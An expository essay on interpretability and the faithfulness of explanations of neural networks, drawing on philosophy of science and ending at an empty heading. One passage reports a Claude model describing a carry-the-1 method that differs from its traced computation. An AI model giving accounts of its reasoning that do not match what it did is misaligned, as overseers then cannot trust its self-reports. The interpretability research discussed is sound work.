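# Can an explanation of a learned model be checked against the model itself?

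## What is a learned model, and what is offered as an explanation of it?

A learned model is a function whose numerical parameters, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Chatbots and image classifiers are neural networks, a family of learned models made up of many simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, until the network does the task well. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge. They don't need to understand the resulting network, and they almost never do, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks.

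Anyone who has a network's file of weights can print every weight and record every activation, the list of numbers that the network computes at one internal layer while processing an input. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that a complete explanation of a network is therefore always available, namely a list of all its operations and parameters. But nobody can read such a list. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its language models "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". People who ask for an explanation want an account that is short enough to understand and still correct about the arithmetic, and Gilpin and colleagues observe that achieving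 both is difficult.

Researchers disagree about how unreadable the raw network is. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal of reading a network like a computer program, and two obstacles to it. The first is that a single neuron, which is one number in an activation, often contributes to several different things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. The second is that even if a researcher found components with clear meanings, there would be large weights between components that are never active together on real data, so those weights would appear to have a function they do not have.

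In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata thinks the field misread its early evidence on the first point. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of a recent model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90% have one main job and only 2 to 4% are still not understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Even if the figures hold, turning a list of jobs into a procedure requires finding out how thousands of neurons combine on a given input. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a full account of that kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the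 team has moved much of its effort to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

### The main forms of explanation

Every explanation offered in place of the full listing is a selection or a substitute. The oldest common form is the feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The highest scores might fall on the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Formally, the explanation is a list (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) of real numbers, one for each of the *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input.

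To score a word, some methods delete or mask it and measure how much the output changes. Others take the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in the word's numerical representation. Shapley methods estimate what the word adds to many different combinations of the other words. Sun notes that no such list can express a relation between words, because each word is scored separately. In the example, "Rodney" matters because the name occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Some methods therefore score pairs or groups of words.

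A rationale is a coarser explanation that selects a subset of the input as the basis of the output and drops the rest. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write *S* for the retained features and **x**ₛ for a version of the input in which everything outside *S* is set to a neutral baseline value. Several perturbation scores start by comparing the output of the model *f* on the rationale alone, *f*(**x**ₛ), with its original output, *f*(**x**).

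A surrogate model is a simpler model that someone builds and reads in place of the original. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of one input, records the network's output on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. For a loan application, the formula might give income a positive weight and missed payments a larger negative weight. At best, the formula holds only for applications close to that one. Other surrogates try to approximate the whole model with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Gilpin and colleagues report that one such method, DeepRED, produces trees that match the network closely but can grow quite large, which makes them harder to read.

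Attributions, rationales and surrogates describe a model's inputs and outputs, while other explanations cover what happens between them. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information. In one experiment that Gilpin and colleagues describe, a network had learned to classify images of objects, and a simple classifier given only the output of an internal layer could make fine-grained distinctions between bird species. The layer's output therefore contained information about species, but a probe alone cannot show whether the network used that information in its own task.

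A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People work out what the directions stand for afterwards, whereas with a probe the researcher chooses the concept in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how the directions are learned and labelled. Training rewards the autoencoder only for rebuilding the activation from a small number of directions, whether or not a human can interpret them. A person or another model then looks at the inputs on which a direction is most active and writes a label for what they have in common, such as "Texas". The label is thus a conjecture by a reader who has seen some of the inputs.

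A circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour, the mechanism being the internal states and steps through which the model gets from input to output. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an unusually complete specimen. In the programming language Python a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. Their circuit for choosing the right mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps:

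1. Near the input, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark, and so flags where a quotation begins. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, and so records the kind.
2. Much later in the network an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, finds the position that the first neuron flagged and copies over the value of the second. The network then outputs the matching mark.

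Gao and colleagues found the circuit in a model they had trained with the great majority of its weights forced to zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Even then, each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher roughly a day. In ordinary models of comparable quality, the smallest circuits for the same tasks were about sixteen times larger.

The last kind of explanation is an account in natural language, and such accounts can look alike on the page even when they are produced in very different ways. Some systems have a component, trained on a large collection of human explanations, that writes a "because" sentence after the decision. A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer, written either afterwards or as a chain of thought, the step-by-step working that precedes the answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works from a model's internal activations.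 It is a pair of language models, one of which receives an activation where a word would normally enter and turns it into a few short fragments of English, while the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Šekrst and Geld describe a case in which a model had written the first line of a couplet, and the NLA's text for that point mentioned an intention to end the next line with "rabbit".

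### Three relations that are easy to run together

Someone who calls an explanation "good" may have any of three relations in mind, and an example from Anthropic shows how they differ. Researchers there asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. But when the researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit precisely, and the two combined to produce the answer.

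Reliability is a relation between model and world, namely whether the model's outputs agree with the facts. On this sum they did. Plausibility is a relation between explanation and reader, and an account that mentions carrying the 1 will convince almost anybody. Faithfulness is a relation between explanation and model. If the tracing is right, the account is not faithful, because it describes a correct way to add but not the way this model added.

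Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write the chain as *f* ← *h*\* ← *g*\*, where *f* is the phenomenon, *h*\* the model that approximates it and *g*\* the explanation that approximates the model. They are concerned with scientists who train a network on, say, medical or climate data, explain the network and take the result as a discovery about the disease or the climate. They argue that this does not follow even if both links are perfect. Scientists establish reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison examines the internal structure of the phenomenon, so the model could reach the right outcomes by a different process, as Claude did with the sum. A faithful explanation may still suggest a hypothesis worth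 testing, but the support for it has to come from independent theory or from experiments on the phenomenon. The argument seems sound, and it has a useful converse: showing that an explanation is true of the world does not show that it is true of the model.

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) made much the same division earlier, under other names. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an interpretation "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models". The third term, relevancy, is whether an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A patient and a statistician, for example, may want different, though consistent, things from the same genetic model. Relevancy is not quite the same as plausibility, and Sun likewise distinguishes plausibility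 from utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that most later work cites. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Both are matters of degree. Because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found, and they ask for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

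The terms for these definitions are not standardized. Jacovi and Goldberg list "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy", "accountability", "transparency" and "robustness" among the names used for faithfulness or something close to it, and "persuasiveness" among those used for plausibility. These names can differ in meaning. Fidelity, for instance, often means only how frequently a surrogate gives the same output as the original, and a surrogate could score well on that while working quite differently. Subhash and colleagues found the same term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same quantity, so a reader has to look up the formula behind a claim of high fidelity.

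The definition of faithfulness also leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how two such processes could be compared, as Jacovi and Goldberg themselves point out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticizes their framework for leaving the operational details "under-specified" and proposes measuring faithfulness by how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model. Others measure it differently, and they also disagree about what distinguishes explaining a model from merely describing it.

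### Who could check?

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation of a real tool of this kind, COMPAS, which is widely used in criminal justice. The investigation found its predictions unreliable and racially biased. An explanation of a high score might cite earlier convictions when the score in fact depends mostly on the defendant's postcode. The judge could then find the reason sensible and give the score weight, while the defence lawyer disputes the convictions without success and never raises the postcode. Without an explanation, the judge might have remained wary. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

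Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation of a model is correct by inspecting it. If they understood the model, they would not need the explanation, and if they do not understand it, they cannot tell whether the explanation is right. They can only report whether it seems reasonable to them, which is a judgment of plausibility. For similar reasons, one cannot collect a set of correct explanations and grade new ones against it, as one would with labelled photographs of cats, because no annotator knows which explanations are correct. The right answers to the task cannot serve as a standard either, because wrong predictions also have a mechanism, and a faithful explanation has to report that mechanism rather than the one the model should have had.

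This is a strong argument against asking readers for their opinion, but it does not show that checking is impossible. A person who doesn't know how a model works can still use an explanation to predict what the model should do under some new condition, then set up that condition and look. This requires access to the model, which is often available, and a test whose outcome depends on the mechanism rather than on how the explanation reads. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreement on such a test. Each work they surveyed used its own, based on assumptions about models that were mostly left unstated.

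Anthropic could reject the claim that the model carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, because it had traced paths to compare the claim with. But the traced paths are also an explanation that needs checking. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artifacts that do not reflect what the model does.

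## When does a description of a model explain it?

Anthropic's example of 36 and 59 comes from a large model whose workings remain mostly unknown. A small imaginary network makes it easier to see what an explanation adds to a description. The network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and correctly outputs whether their sum is "odd" or "even" for all 10,000 possible pairs. Someone asks why it outputs "odd" for 36 and 59.

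The full list of weights, with the arithmetic that turns the two numbers into the output, is a true description of the network. So is a table of its outputs for all 10,000 pairs, or a summary of that table, such as the fact that half the outputs are "odd". A mechanism would be another kind of answer, and at least two are possible. The network might work out from the last digit of each number whether that number is odd, and output "odd" when exactly one of them is (the comparing mechanism). Or it might add the numbers first and then test whether the total is odd (the adding mechanism).

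The two mechanisms agree on every pair, because a sum is odd exactly when one number is odd and the other even. In symbols, (*a* + *b*) mod 2 = (*a* mod 2 + *b* mod 2) mod 2, where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. A list of outputs therefore cannot show which mechanism the model uses. Attributions that change one digit at a time and record the output cannot show this either. Changing a tens digit never alters the answer, so the last digits get all the credit under both mechanisms.

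The two descriptions differ in what should happen when an experimenter changes an internal state. If the network adds, some state holds the total 95, and changing it to 96 should turn the output to "even". If the network compares, changing a stored total should do nothing, even if one happens to be there, but changing the state that records that 36 is even should turn the output to "even". The experimenter has to choose the change carefully, because replacing 95 with 85 would leave the output "odd" whether or not the network uses the total.

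### Deriving the output

Modern philosophical debate about explanation largely starts from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which distinguishes the question "why?" from the question "what?". In one of its examples, a thermometer is dropped into hot water, and its mercury first falls and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass does. The explanation combines particular conditions, such as the hot water, with general laws, such as those of thermal expansion, which together imply the event.

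Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The event must follow logically from the explaining statements, and those statements must include general laws that the derivation needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. The summary of the parity network fails the first requirement, because the output for 36 and 59 doesn't follow from the fact that half the outputs are "odd". The output does follow from the table, but only because the table already contains it, and the table fails the second requirement because it contains no law.

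Rewriting the table as one general sentence, "for every pair listed here, the network gives the listed output", would not make it an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim imagine a basket that happens to hold only red apples. "Every apple in this basket is red" is true and general in form, but nobody would accept it as the reason why a particular apple in the basket is red. Kepler's laws also cover a limited number of objects, the planets, but unlike the sentence about the basket, they follow from wider laws.

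The full list of weights, by contrast, meets all four requirements despite being unreadable, if the rules of arithmetic that the machine follows count as laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a complete trace of a network's computation on an input amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does. Whichever of the two mechanisms is true also meets all four requirements, and its rival fails only on truth. Hempel and Oppenheim are right to require truth, but the rest of their analysis does not help identify the true mechanism. They hold that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and the two mechanisms predict the output equally well.

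Later critics found derivations that fail to explain their conclusions because they go from effect to cause. Salmon's *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* discusses a standard example. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the position of the sun, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. One can also derive the pole's height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The same problem arises with the parity network. Since the network is always right, its output "odd" and the first number, 36, together imply that the second number is odd, but the output did not make that number odd.

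Hempel and Oppenheim also acknowledge a gap in their account, which matters more for networks than for thermometers. Researchers often want to explain a regularity in a network's behaviour, such as why it gets every pair right, rather than a single output. Hempel and Oppenheim restrict their exact definition to single events because they could not find a way to exclude pointless derivations of regularities. For example, Kepler's laws follow from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law of gases, but this derivation only uses Kepler's laws to explain themselves. Similarly, the first hundred rows of the parity table follow from the whole table, but the whole table doesn't explain them.

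### Matching the behaviour and matching the mechanism

Deriving an output does not show how it is produced. *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (Salmon, 1984) defends a causal account and contrasts two conceptions of explanation. In the classic form of the epistemic conception, an explanation gives people grounds to expect the event. On the ontic conception, an explanation shows how the event fits into patterns, usually causal ones, that exist whether or not anyone knows of them.

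Explaining an event is different from having good reason to expect it. Salmon uses the philosopher Peter Railton's example of a radioactive atom. The atom's decay at a given moment may be very improbable, even though physicists know the law that governs it. The parity network is the opposite case. Anyone who knows that it has never been wrong will confidently expect "odd" for 36 and 59, but may know nothing about what happens inside it. On the ontic conception, the comparing mechanism explains the output only if that mechanism produced it.

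Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, names two kinds of model that fall short of this. Some models only save the phenomenon, reproducing the pattern of inputs and outputs without describing what happens in between. Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicts where a planet will appear, but nobody now believes that its circles move the planets. The parity table is a perfect model of this sort. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that *could* produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually model describes the ones that do. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce a person's skill at multiplication, but most people do not multiply that way. Until somebody examines the inside of the parity network, both of its proposed mechanisms are how-possibly models.

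Craver's main case is the set of equations that the physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equations predict the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, among other things, and the work won a Nobel Prize. In the equations, the flow of sodium depends on the term *m*³*h*. Hodgkin and Huxley could read this term as the probability that three particles have moved into place in the cell's membrane and that no fourth particle is blocking the way. But they warned that "equations of very different form" would probably have predicted the pulse equally well, and that the success of their equations was no evidence for the particles. Craver quotes a later neuroscientist, Michael Mauk, as saying that lookup tables could have replaced that part of the model. Craver thinks the explanation came later, when researchers isolated the protein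 channels that let the ions through and learned how those channels open and close.

Craver concedes that examples alone cannot settle whether Hodgkin and Huxley were too modest, and whether a model that predicts everything we care about has thereby explained it. He instead gives a practical reason for wanting more than prediction, which he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. An explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, including what would happen if somebody interfered with the system. Craver illustrates what can go wrong without one using experiments by Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to push from the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they still pushed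 from the farther end, apparently because they had learned a rule that worked without understanding why it did.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, summarise Woodward's criterion for a direct cause. *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. The parity table can answer some what-if questions. It shows that the output would have been "even" if the second number had been 58, and for any given pair it also shows what the output would have been for each of the other 9,999. But it can't answer questions about changes to the network itself. Both mechanisms answer some of those questions, and their answers differ, so an experimenter can show that at least one of the mechanisms is wrong by overwriting an internal state.

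The same limit applies to more elaborate stand-ins. Šekrst and Geld note that a test comparing only outputs cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs.

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation has to identify a system's working parts. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) replies to Craver by arguing that psychological models of abilities such as recognising and categorising objects can meet the normal standards for explanations although they are not mechanistic. Craver worries that functional accounts of this general kind can erase the distinction between how a system might work and how it does work.

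The parity network suggests a middle position. The explanation "compare the last digits" names no neurons, but that would be a strange reason to reject it if the fact that 36 is even turned out to be spread across forty of them. The explanation does need to include some claim about what happens inside the network, for instance that changing a particular internal state would change the output in a specified way. Without such a claim, it may consist of what Craver calls filler terms. Words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can be used where nobody knows what happens. "The network encodes both numbers and processes their parity" sounds like a mechanism, but it is compatible with comparing the numbers, adding them, and many other operations.

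### Summaries of predictions

Much of what people call explanation in machine learning may only describe a model's outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this criticism of methods that build a second model to explain the first. In Rudin's example, a black-box model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a second model could match the predictions fairly well by predicting an arrest because someone is black. The second model would be reasonably accurate about the black box's predictions but would wrongly imply that the black box uses race.

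Rudin thinks something like this happened when ProPublica, a news organisation, investigated COMPAS and found it racially biased. ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that the scores depend on race even among people of the same age and criminal history. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not appear to be linear. If it is not, the conclusion is unsafe, because a formula that gets the effect of age wrong may attribute part of that effect to any other variable correlated with age, including race. COMPAS is proprietary, and Rudin claims only that it may well not use race and that ProPublica's formula could not settle whether it does.

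The error would show if someone changed a defendant's recorded race and left age and criminal history as they are. The prediction of the black box in Rudin's example would stay the same, but the stand-in's would change. More test cases could expose this stand-in, since some real defendants will not fit the correlation. The two parity mechanisms are a harder case because they give the same output on every input.

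Rudin proposes using terms such as "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends", rather than "explanations", for methods that show how predictions vary with features. Rudin also argues that a stand-in must be wrong somewhere, but the case for renaming does not depend on this, since a stand-in could match nearly every prediction and still use different features. The proposal seems right, and the summaries are still useful. If a risk tool gives black defendants higher scores on average, a court may want to know that whatever the cause, but the difference in scores does not establish which features the tool uses.

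For high-stakes decisions, Rudin prefers models that people can read directly to stand-ins. One such model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this short list is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. The complete description of this model also explains it, so when a complete list of a network's weights fails to explain the network, the reason is the list's length.

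### Whose question?

The full list of weights is therefore an awkward case for any account that considers only causes. Anyone with the weights and a computer can work out the effect of any change to the network, and so can answer more what-if questions than with either parity mechanism. Yet Millière and Buckner write that a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular situation. They use the name "Re-description Fallacy" for attempts to settle what a model can do by restating its operation as matrix multiplication or next-word prediction. Like them, Craver considers the reader as well as the model, and he expects an ideally complete description of a mechanism to be "utterly unilluminating to human beings" because they can keep track of only so much.

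According to Salmon, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, whereas earlier philosophers had left out the context. In van Fraassen's theory, an explanation answers a why-question, and the same words can express different questions depending on the context. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam ate it rather than Eve, why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he ate an apple rather than a pear.

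Formally, a question is a triple *Q* = ⟨*P*ₖ, *X*, *R*⟩. *P*ₖ is the fact to be explained, *X* is the contrast class (the fact together with the alternatives the questioner has in mind), and *R* is the relation an answer must bear to the fact and its alternatives to count as relevant. An answer has the form "*P*ₖ, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". It requires that *A* and *P*ₖ are true, that every other member of *X* is false, and that *A* bears *R* to *P*ₖ and *X*.

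On this view, the parity network has no single explanation. If the question is why it outputs "odd" for 36 and 59 but "even" for 36 and 58, it may be enough to answer that 59 is odd and 58 is even. If the question is why half of all its outputs are "odd", a good answer is that the network is always right and 5,000 of the 10,000 sums are odd, because the range from 0 to 99 contains fifty odd and fifty even numbers. Neither answer mentions an internal state, and adding one would distract from the answer. The questioner needs a mechanism when the question is how the network gets from the numbers to the answer. The summary that failed to explain one output is here a fact that has its own explanation.

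Kitcher and Salmon pointed out a serious weakness in the theory in 1987, which is that its formal part doesn't restrict the relation *R*. Salmon imagines someone who asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and takes the influence of the stars to be the relevant relation. A true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth then counts as an answer. With a suitable astrological theory, it even gets the highest possible rating on van Fraassen's criteria for a good answer, because it is certainly true, it favours that date over the others, and no rival answer does better. Van Fraassen says informally that the relevant factors must be scientifically relevant, but it has proved hard to state in general what makes a relation one of genuine relevance.

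This matters when language models explain their own answers. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a good explanation of why 95 is the correct sum, even if it is a false explanation of how the model reached 95. A pragmatist can accept it as a justification while rejecting it as an account of the mechanism. It misleads only when someone asks for the mechanism and mistakes the justification for it.

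In this form the pragmatic view is close to Craver's. Craver grants that the information people need varies with the context, but holds that once the context has fixed the question, the relevance of a piece of information is as objective as any other fact. The best way to combine the two views seems to be to let the questioner's interests determine the question and how much detail is enough, while the truth of an answer depends on the model.

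### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop the ontic view of explanation for neural networks. To define mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains networks by their internal causes, they propose that its explanations must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers the network, not the software around it. A language model, for example, outputs probabilities for the next token, and a separate program picks one. The explanation does not cover that program or any search tools or additional models, which are part of the wider system.

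An ontic explanation must refer to things that exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example of an explanation that isn't ontic, in which a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. The steps are causal, but the explanation fails because the aether doesn't exist. Likewise, the adding mechanism is ontic only if some state of the parity network holds the total.

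A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" names real things but gives no steps. "The rod expands because all metals expand when heated" cites a law, which is close to what Hempel and Oppenheim asked for, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the explanation to say that the atoms vibrate more strongly and move further apart. They also exclude explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". "The network outputs 'odd' because its job is to detect odd sums" would fail for the same reason.

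*Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), defines a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions. Both parity mechanisms meet this requirement, since each implies what should happen when someone changes a stored total. The sentence about encoding the numbers and processing their parity yields no testable predictions.

These conditions lead to a stricter notion of faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs "behavioural faithfulness", and the two parity mechanisms score equally on it. What they call explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation to imply an intermediate state **s**ᵢ for each layer *i* of the network, and depends on how closely these states match the real activations **x**ᵢ over a chosen range of inputs. A copy of the weights would match every activation exactly, so a perfect score does not make an explanation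 a good one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and describe good explanations as compressions that help people understand.

A pragmatist would object to at least three of the conditions. Someone who asks why a chatbot gave bad advice is dealing with the whole system, and the cause may lie outside the model, in a search tool or the program that picks the words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that only systems act in the world, and that explaining the model alone may not be enough for complicated ones. The ontic condition rules out simplifications that correspond to nothing in the network, even if they answer the question well enough. The causal-mechanistic condition rules out the best answer to why half the parity network's outputs are "odd", because that answer counts odd and even numbers and doesn't describe a chain of causes inside the network. The pragmatist has less reason to reject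 the falsifiability condition, because van Fraassen also requires answers to be true, and people need some way to check whether they are.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are defining one kind of research, and that other kinds may be just as valuable. They also agree that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

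They do, however, hold that a network contains one thing for explanations to match, which they call the ur-explanation. This is an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They adapt a well-known argument for believing in the unobservable objects of physics, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They reason that a network that predicts new data very well has probably learned real structure, and that a researcher's explanation has probably found that structure if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions.

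The second half of the argument is persuasive because an explanation that predicts internal states can fail in many more ways than one that predicts only outputs. But it shows only that an explanation that passes is approximately true, not that it is the only one. A coarse account and a fine one could both predict the activations of the same network well enough to pass.

Having several accounts of the same model is a problem when they conflict, and they can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research groups studying the same algorithmic task explained the same model in ways that both appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Appealing to context does not remove the conflict, because both groups were asking how the same network does the same task.

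## Can a simplified explanation be true of the model?

When two explanations of one network contradict each other, at least one of them is false. Rudin makes a more general charge, that any explanation simpler than the model must be false somewhere. By "explanation" Rudin means a surrogate model. The argument is a dilemma:

1. A separate explanation either matches what the black box computes completely or fails to match it somewhere.
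2. If it matches completely, it equals the black box, and people could use it and discard the original.
3. If it fails somewhere, it is wrong for some inputs. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
4. People who cannot know whether an explanation is correct cannot know whether to trust it, or whether to trust the black box.
5. So nobody should rely on black boxes with separate explanations for high-stakes decisions.

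The 90% figure may be too high. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. These figures measure only how often the outputs match, so the share of explanations that cite the right features could be even lower.

The second premise is true of surrogates but not of every explanation. "Changing a tens digit never changes the output" holds for all 10,000 inputs of the parity network, even though it leaves out too much to be used in place of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg overlook the possibility that an explanation can omit information without being wrong when they argue that an explanation loses information and must therefore deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs.

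Rudin has a different complaint, that partial explanations can leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's output. In Rudin's example, a picture of a dog has essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Both maps may mark the right pixels, but neither explains how the network gets from those pixels to either label.

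### Models that people can read directly

Rudin's remedy is to use models that are interpretable by design, such as the short rule list for predicting arrests, so that no second model is needed. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results helped far more, because it exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but thinks some interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. The remedy is not yet available for chatbots, because nobody has a readable model that does the same work.

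Jacovi and Goldberg reply that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. They give the example of attention weights, which set how much an attention head draws on each word. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered. Others then trained models that mimicked the original model's predictions but had different attention weights, which cast doubt on that explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that explanations from supposedly interpretable models must pass the same tests as any others.

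This reply is strong against models with one readable part inside an opaque network, but it has little force against a list of three rules. Anyone can apply the rules by hand and reach the model's output by the model's own steps, so they would only need to verify that the court's software runs those rules.

### Idealised models of a model

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) answers an objection similar to Rudin's dilemma, that surrogates merely rationalise a model's decisions. Critics of medical AI have called such explanations "fool's gold" that gives people "ersatz understanding". The most defensible version of the objection, according to Fleisher, is that a surrogate computes a different function from the original model and doesn't match its outputs perfectly, so it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher accepts both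 faults but denies that the conclusion follows, because many successful scientific models have the same faults.

The standard example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure *P*, volume *V*, quantity *n* and temperature *T* through a constant *R*. The model behind it treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and do not attract one another. No molecules are like this, and philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. The van der Waals equation, which allows for interactions between molecules, is more accurate, but a student who learns the simpler law still gains some real understanding of gases.

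Some idealisations are more drastic. Vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to others that have failed to find a meal, and biologists explain how this habit could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which bats that share do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make the effect of sharing harder to see.

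Fleisher names three signs that a falsehood is an idealisation rather than a mistake, and finds all three in LIME's linear formulas:

- **Simplification.** A person could work out LIME's formula with pen and paper. Fleisher admits that this is weak evidence by itself, because a simple model can also be plainly wrong.
- **Flagging.** The gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero, which tells a competent user that they hardly matter. LIME similarly greys out the parts of a picture that made little difference. In one well-known case, a classifier could tell wolves from huskies, but LIME highlighted the snow in the background and not the animals. The training pictures happened to show wolves in snow.
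- **Focus.** LIME gives most weight to small changes to the input, and so ignores features that matter only when they change a lot. A refused loan applicant may find this useful, because a small rise in income is easier to achieve than a transformed financial history.

On Fleisher's account, people understand a decision if they accept an explanation that contains information about its causes and they can use that information. Someone who understands the wolf classifier should be able to predict that it may label a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

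The argument refutes the claim that a surrogate can never give understanding. The 2026 paper *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* still raises the objection, but overstates it. It describes these explanations as coming from a separate mechanism "with no formal connection to the original model", but LIME fits its formula to the original model's outputs.

Fleisher does not claim that surrogates usually succeed, and concedes that LIME and SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, can name different features as the most important for the same decision. Fleisher proposes judging surrogates as scientists judge other models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases. However, while physicists know roughly where the gas law breaks down, for example at high pressure, people who use LIME on a large network seldom know where its formula breaks down.

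### Which distortions are legitimate?

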